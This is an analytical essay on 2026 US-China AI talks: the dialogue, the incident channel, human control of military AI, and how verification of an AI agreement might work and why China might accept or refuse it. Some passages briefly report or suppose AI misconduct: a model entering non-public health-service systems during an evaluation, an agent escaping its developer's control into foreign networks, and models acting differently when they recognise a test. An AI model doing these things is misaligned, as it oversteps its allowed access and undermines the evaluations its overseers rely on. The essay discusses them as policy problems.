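American and Chinese diplomats and security officials held a first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where China complained about American technology restrictions. The Biden administration left office without a second round. In 2026 the subject moved into trade talks. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed it in New York on 20 September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

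The trade talks meet regularly and involve officials close to both leaders, so the AI dialogue is more likely to last than the Geneva talks were. But AI safety is now on the same agenda as tariffs, chips and rare earths, so either side could suspend the AI dialogue during a trade dispute, as China did with the arms control consultations.

Xi and Trump met at the White House four days later, during Xi's state visit. Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length from the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, which is more ambitious. In that account, Xi says the two countries can continue their dialogue, jointly prevent the misuse of AI and keep the technology under human control. Trump says they should strengthen cooperation because AI "concerns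 the future of humanity".

At the end of the visit, each government published a list of results: the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The table compares the passages and each side's later statements.

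| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Testing of models before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Not in the September list or the November account |
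| Human control | Human judgment "firmly in command", according to Bessent | AI should always remain under human control, according to Xi |
| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved, according to Bessent | Not in the November account |
| Wider rules | No drift toward global governance | The UN as main channel |

The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little while the American government uses "super intelligence" for all AI. It could matter if negotiators later wrote rules for "super intelligence" and one side took the term to mean only systems far more capable than people.

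The two governments disagree more seriously about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China wants it to contribute to wider rules. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington but that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). On 23 October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further, proposing that the two countries "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

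Wang's proposal is harder than the incident channel to reconcile with China's objection to exclusive groups, because its rules would apply to everyone. Even if the UN had to approve the rules, other governments would have little influence over a text that the United States and China had already agreed on.

Sovereignty appears in the general terms of the September agreement but not in its passage on AI. The first item on China's list is a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang said this includes respecting each other's sovereignty and choice of social system and development path, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). If American officials later asked to examine a Chinese model, China could cite this item to object. It would have little basis for citing the item against the incident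 channel, because each government would decide for itself what to report.

### Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that at the next meeting he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". On 16 November the US government tightened its chip restrictions again, extending them to foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The same day, the Chinese foreign ministry answered questions about the San Francisco Declaration.

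Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the leaders, and reports no reply from Trump on AI. The account does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

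Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, both governments can say they already meet the minimum. Trump rejected global AI regulation that same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

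Bessent gave a more definite account on 20 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

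These sentences describe promises of very different scope. The first would cover an automatic gun that shoots down an incoming drone, because firing is a military decision. The last would probably allow that gun, and swarms of drones that choose their own targets, if a commander had launched the operation. Bessent also spoke of human *involvement*, which is weaker than the human *control* over nuclear decisions that Xi and Biden affirmed in 2024. A soldier who can only watch a system choose its targets is arguably involved but not in control.

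Bessent's account may be accurate even though Beijing has not confirmed it. China has repeatedly called for human control of weapons, most recently in its 2025 white paper on arms control and at A Coruña, and short summaries of a leaders' meeting leave many things out. But in 2024 both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, so anyone could hold either of them to it. The 2026 understanding rests on an American official's description, which China could later dispute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

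It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) said the dialogue would happen in Shenzhen, so officials may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

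### Making the incident channel work

The channel still needs rules on what to report, who responds and what happens next. Before the September summit, American negotiators proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. That threshold would keep out trivial reports, but each government would decide for itself what threatens national security.

An incident in June 2026 shows where the United States and China might disagree. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's individual records had been accessed, EconoTimes reports. If the model had entered a Chinese government server, American officials might have seen a minor technical fault that did not need reporting. Under the position China gave the UN in 2021, entering another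 state's network without permission is unlawful even if nothing is damaged, so China might expect an alert and treat silence as concealment.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that the United States or China could mistake a technical failure for an attack. He points to the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model, but argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these. IAPS's proposal for shared definitions and a joint review after each incident would address LaRoche's concern more directly, but it would require more openness than Chan's first step.

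China has already accepted a duty to report some nuclear accidents. Since 1987 it has belonged to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, a member must promptly notify the countries that may be affected. The convention also lists what the notice should contain, including the time, place, probable cause and expected spread. An AI agreement could similarly set a threshold based on effects outside the country and list the facts to report. For example, it could require a government to report any AI agent that had left its developer's control and entered foreign networks, and to say which systems the agent was known to have reached and how to recognise the agent.

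The comparison with nuclear accidents fails in one important respect, because AI incidents are easier to hide. Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, so a government that hides a large release is likely to be caught. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave traces, but the victim often cannot tell who built it or whether anyone sent it deliberately. Governments therefore have more to gain from hiding an AI incident. They may also fear that notifying other states will be treated as a confession, particularly as China says that states must not knowingly let others use their territory for harmful operations. A clause stating that giving notice is not an admission of legal responsibility would reduce that fear.

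A crisis channel also works only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September, the two governments announced the AI channel and a planned memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. They have not said who will staff the AI channel or whether it will connect to the military one. If a Chinese military system malfunctioned near Taiwan, officials would lose time deciding whether to call the Pentagon or the Treasury.

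### Outside checks, accepted or offered

None of the texts China has accepted lets outsiders check whether it is complying. China would choose what information to send through the channel, and the United States could not demand records or visit a laboratory to confirm it. The texts China declined did not provide for inspection either, so its refusals are not evidence that it would reject outside checks on AI.

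China was also not part of the groups that went furthest on testing. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller set of governments and leading AI companies, without China, backed government testing of advanced models before and after release. A year later the United States and nine other founding members launched an international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models. The network left China out and went on to run joint tests. In February 2025 Chinese institutions presented their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris.

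The Western governments had a security reason for excluding China. Evaluators who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon or break into a power grid learn a good deal about how to do these things, and the governments might not want to share that knowledge with a rival. But they also gave up the chance to find out what China would accept.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be the first step towards such an offer. It could let each government learn how the other tests for dangerous abilities, without seeing the results or getting access to the other's models. No government is publicly known to have asked China for more than that, such as permission to test an unreleased Chinese model or count the chips in a Chinese data centre. If the United States asked, it would probably have to offer Chinese experts the same access, and Kratsios's warning about global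 governance suggests that Washington is not ready to do so.

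## Whether sovereignty is the real obstacle

China has apparently never had to answer a request for access to an unreleased AI model or a data centre, so any account of why it would refuse is partly a guess. Its diplomats would probably cite sovereignty, but China could have other reasons. Inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets, limits on AI could keep China behind the United States, and Beijing may doubt that Washington's concern about safety is sincere. The main obstacle could also be Washington, which has not offered China a serious deal and rejects international control of its own AI.

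If sovereignty is the real obstacle, we should expect China to care most about who writes the rules. It would refuse even harmless checks that a coalition designed without it, but would consider revealing ones if it had helped to design them. Under the other explanations, we would expect different behavior.

### What inspectors might learn

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms because the inspections that would prove compliance can also put a state at risk. Inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. This helps explain why rivals continue expensive arms races when they could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its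 compliance by allowing inspections.

They formalise this in a model of two countries. Country B can try to build new weapons at a cost k, and each attempt succeeds with probability λ. If an attempt fails, country A still detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B admits inspectors. B will keep an agreement not to arm only if:

δS(λ + τ(1 − λ)) ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the two countries together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is the most A can offer B for complying, so it is also the most B can lose by cheating. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. δ, which is less than one, discounts future gains and losses. The left side is B's largest possible loss multiplied by the chance that A finds out, and the right side is B's expected gain from cheating minus the cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so B would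 cheat if monitoring fell below a certain level.

There may also be a maximum, because the more A learns about B, the better A would do in a conflict. At some point, A would gain more by exploiting its knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspectors would learn nothing of military value, a deal is always possible in this model, however tempting it is to cheat.

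Sovereignty plays no part in the model, and the historical cases suggest that the problem can affect any state. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, democratic Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. Limits on large warships were more successful because governments could check them by spying. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons that each could monitor from outside, and accepted inspections only in the rare cases where both thought the risk was small.

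Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse for a state that controls the press and keeps the relevant work in military or other government facilities, since it has more to hide. This gives China more reason than the United States to fear the same inspection, regardless of China's views on sovereignty. But many Chinese data centres belong to commercial companies, which probably hold fewer state secrets than a military laboratory.

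*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) discusses how technology with both civilian and military uses makes matters harder. Daley borrows the paper's comparison between missiles in silos, which are large, fixed and easy to identify, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. In his view, AI falls between the two. A large training cluster is easy to see, but it may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and permitted research side by side. Someone measuring its computing could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

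Daley also warns that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A foreign government could store harmless-looking records and analyse them years later with more capable AI. A country that fears this will release less data, so its rival will be less certain that the country is complying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then demand more access, which revives the original fear.

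If the obstacle is protecting secrets, China would probably accept checks that reveal little, no matter who designs them, and refuse checks that reveal a lot, even under rules it helped write. This fits its record in arms control, where it has accepted hundreds of inspections at chemical plants but none of its nuclear arsenal.

### Limits that favour the leader

The same limit can affect countries very differently. If a treaty froze the size of training runs at today's level, American companies would keep their advantage in chips and China would lose its chance to catch up. China makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons, saying that the two countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before it joins disarmament talks.

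If this is the obstacle, we should expect China to refuse caps but welcome monitoring without them, because it would learn about American progress without having to slow its own. Daley argues that if a large lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have no reason to warn its rivals about what it was doing. On this explanation, Washington would be more likely than Beijing to refuse his proposal for declaring large training runs.

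China's competitive position is also changing quickly. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by about 3 percent after DeepSeek's September release, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmark scores can make a gap look small when the leading models are close to full marks, and they do not measure China's shortage of advanced chips. Even so, China's objection to caps should weaken as it catches up. If it overtook the United States, it would have the leader's reasons to refuse both caps and monitoring, so its interest in an agreement may be greatest when the two countries are roughly level.

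### Distrust of American motives

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country does not have to trust its rival's promises if it can monitor compliance well enough. But better monitoring does not help a country that distrusts the rules themselves. Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, expresses this distrust in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, and argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and give export controls "a respectable name".

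Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first made available only to selected institutions in April 2026. The standards for calling such a model dangerous came mainly from American institutions, and Dong thinks access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record. A developer worried only about misuse might have chosen much the same institutions, since a government has good reason to keep a powerful hacking tool from its rivals. Dong accepts that the dangers are real but complains that it is hard to tell a safety measure from a trade barrier when both are described in the same words.

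Recent events have given both sides more reasons for suspicion. Xiao recounts that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after China's Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, amid accusations that Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models. Washington also restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots on cybersecurity grounds. In China, a national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned staff from using the model.

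If distrust is the obstacle, China's answer should depend on who built the testing equipment and what the United States has done recently. Xiao therefore advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it is still unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. If it was postponed, that would be consistent with Xiao's warning, but officials could have had many other reasons to postpone it.

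### What Washington has refused

At a high-level UN Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that agreements had to be verifiable because countries might not trust one another, according to a transcript of *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He also used sovereignty as an argument for oversight, warning governments not to give theirs up to AI companies or their models.

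Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States at the same meeting, said his government would not accept "centralized control and global governance of AI" by any international organisation. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the General Assembly began its new dialogue on AI governance the next day. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* found that the United States was the only country to push back, and that Kratsios's remarks suggested scepticism even of voluntary agreements. Axios (2025) concluded that after an AI disaster, the United States might stay out of any global agreement on how to respond.

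According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, American officials argued that countries should keep control over their own AI policies. This is close to the right of independence that China claims in its cyber sovereignty texts. But China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, while the United States considers it the wrong place to manage AI.

Kratsios repeated the refusal in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration the next day, and that the declaration had no concrete commitments. Brookings noted that the United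 States took part at working level when the UN dialogue met in Geneva in July, and that its representative spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

Trump was blunter in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. He called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would control or stifle the technology. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The newspaper notes that he has repeatedly warned that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China.

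These statements do not rule out a bilateral agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the Shenzhen talks, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the account describes no specific safety mechanism. But an inspectorate is a bureaucracy, and a US government that objects even to voluntary international arrangements is unlikely to let Chinese engineers inspect an American data centre.

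Some American experts also doubt that the time is right. At a Brookings discussion in October, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. China Daily quotes his reply: "The short answer is no." He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before it is worth working out how to enforce one.

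If the lack of an offer is the obstacle, China should start to bargain once Washington proposes a reciprocal deal, though it might still reject the terms. Until then, China risks little by supporting global testing standards, because American opposition makes it unlikely that anyone will ask China to apply them under outside supervision. Washington can also blame China for the lack of a deal without finding out whether China is the obstacle.

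### Where the predictions differ

The table shows the response to expect from China to each of five possible offers if each reason were the only one that mattered. The lack of an offer has no column because, if it were the only reason, the expected response to any serious American proposal would be some bargaining.

| Offer | Sovereignty | Secrets | China is behind | Distrust of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
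| Reciprocal visits to data centres under rules China helped write | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Uncertain |
| Jointly designed tests that release only a score | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The same tests, designed by neutral countries without China | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| The same tests, designed by the US and its allies | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| An equal cap on training at today's level, negotiated with China and checked with little disclosure | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept if it can check American compliance |

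If China accepted the jointly designed tests, outsiders would learn little about its motives, since every explanation allows for that. They would learn more from its response to the third offer, in which neutral countries write the rules. A government that only distrusted American motives would have no reason to refuse, while one that took sovereignty to mean an equal part in making the rules would still object.

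Concern for sovereignty does not fully explain China's conduct in arms control. China remained dissatisfied with the nuclear test ban's inspection rules, although they applied equally to every country and it had helped negotiate them. Secrecy and distrust explain that better. Its routine acceptance of chemical weapons inspectors fits sovereignty and secrecy equally well. Sovereignty is therefore more likely to affect which inspection body China would admit, and on what terms, than whether it would admit one.

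The reasons also reinforce one another. Officials who fear that inspectors will find secrets may sincerely see inspections as an attack on sovereignty, and they will fear inspections more if they think the other side wants to hold China back. If China refused inspections, it would probably be for several of these reasons, and its diplomats would tend to cite the one that sounds most principled.

### What Chinese experts want

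Many Chinese scientists have publicly supported verification. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023 with the British computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bengio, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. Its meetings bring together Chinese and Western scientists and usually end in a joint statement.

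IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, is the most detailed of its statements on checks between states. It calls for research into ways of verifying safety claims while protecting private information. Governments might eventually use these methods to check one another's declarations of large training runs, with the help of independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. The signatories also wanted an international body to ensure that states adopted a minimum set of safety measures, and suggested making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Chinese officials would probably object to the market access condition if a few rich countries controlled the markets and wrote the standards.

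Yao signed this statement, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI. At the next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" (things AI systems must never do) and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two signatories from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. The group also presented its statement to senior Chinese officials.

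The 2026 London statement concentrates on criminals and terrorists. It warns that within a year, attackers with little technical skill will gain some of the hacking abilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). It calls on governments to coordinate prevention and improve their capacity to evaluate models. Xiao also expects progress against this kind of misuse to come first, because neither government wants outsiders to have such abilities.

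Dong is much more critical of the United States but reaches a similar position. Dong rejects the idea that the two countries must rebuild trust before cooperating, and points out that Cold War arms control relied on verification because there was so little trust. Dong wants verification of AI to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", with tests that third parties can repeat. Dong objects to American control of the standards and does not mention sovereignty in the article.

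On military AI, however, Jiang of Fudan University proposes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that the two countries reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons, explore a promise not to attack AI in each other's nuclear command systems, and consider a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. Jiang also wants procedures for emergencies involving unmanned equipment. None of Jiang's eight recommendations involves inspection, although a ban on nuclear-armed drones would be hard to verify without it. Jiang raises sovereignty, but in connection with satellite networks such as Starlink, which can provide internet access across borders.

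The experts thus ask for much more outside checking of civilian AI than of weapons, as one would expect if secrets are the main concern. Their views are weaker evidence of what the government would do. Scholars who join international dialogues or write for foreign readers are probably more interested in cooperation than most of their colleagues, and none of them can make commitments for a ministry. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) also collects encouraging remarks by officials, such as Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework with broad consensus. But a government can support a framework for years before it has to decide whether to admit inspectors. The experts' statements do show that Chinese authorities tolerate public support for outside verification, which would be surprising if the doctrine forbade such verification.

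### Designs that would test the explanations

An offer of reciprocal inspections would test whether China objects because of sovereignty or secrecy. Each government could inspect the same number of the other's data centres every year, under rules they had written together. China could hardly call this an imposition. If it still refused, the likelier reasons would be fear of what inspectors would see or suspicion of how Washington would use it. But equal numbers of visits would not expose both sides equally, because Chinese inspectors might learn more about advanced AI and American inspectors more about a closed political system. Washington could therefore refuse as well, which would support the view that China has never had a serious offer.

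Another approach is for each country to test its own models using methods both have agreed. The Venice signatories wanted developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems were safe, and independent third parties to audit them. They also wanted states to work towards recognising one another's safety rules. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group to meet regularly and compare ways of testing models before release. The China AI Safety and Development Association could take part. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to concerns about AI safety among a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and to years of effort by influential figures in AI policy.

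Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings discussion that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits on either side. He gave the example of models that may behave differently once they recognise a test. This is also a weakness of national testing, because even an honest tester could report a misleading result. Testers could also falsify their results. The two countries could begin by running the same tests on an open model, which each can download, and comparing the scores. China would not have to let anyone in or reveal anything secret. If it refused even that, distrust would be a more likely reason than sovereignty or secrecy.

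Washington could test how much China cares about control by offering the same records and visits under two arrangements. The United States and its allies would run one, and the United States and China would run the other as equals, through a joint secretariat like the one Daley proposes. If China refused both, it would probably be objecting to sharing the information itself. If it refused only the first, the reason could be sovereignty or distrust, and an offer from neutral countries would help to tell them apart.

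The secretariat's technical work could start before a treaty exists. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. He wants a much faster version for AI, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in which engineers would find out what a monitoring system can detect, what sensitive information it exposes and how soon it raises an alarm. China usually holds that arms control verification should follow a specific treaty, so its response to this early work would also show whether it applies that rule to AI.

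The best way to test the secrecy explanation is to see how China responds to checks that disclose very little. Dong notes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. If China accepted such checks but refused visits to data centres, secrecy would be the most likely reason.

The technology does not yet fully remove that worry. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but the results do not show that a whole monitoring system would withstand a hostile state. Intelligence agencies could also combine even a narrow result with satellite images, electricity use and hiring records. Each government would then have to make a political decision about how much doubt about the other's compliance, and how much exposure of its own work, it would accept. To learn how China would decide,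 Washington would have to offer the same tests on American models.
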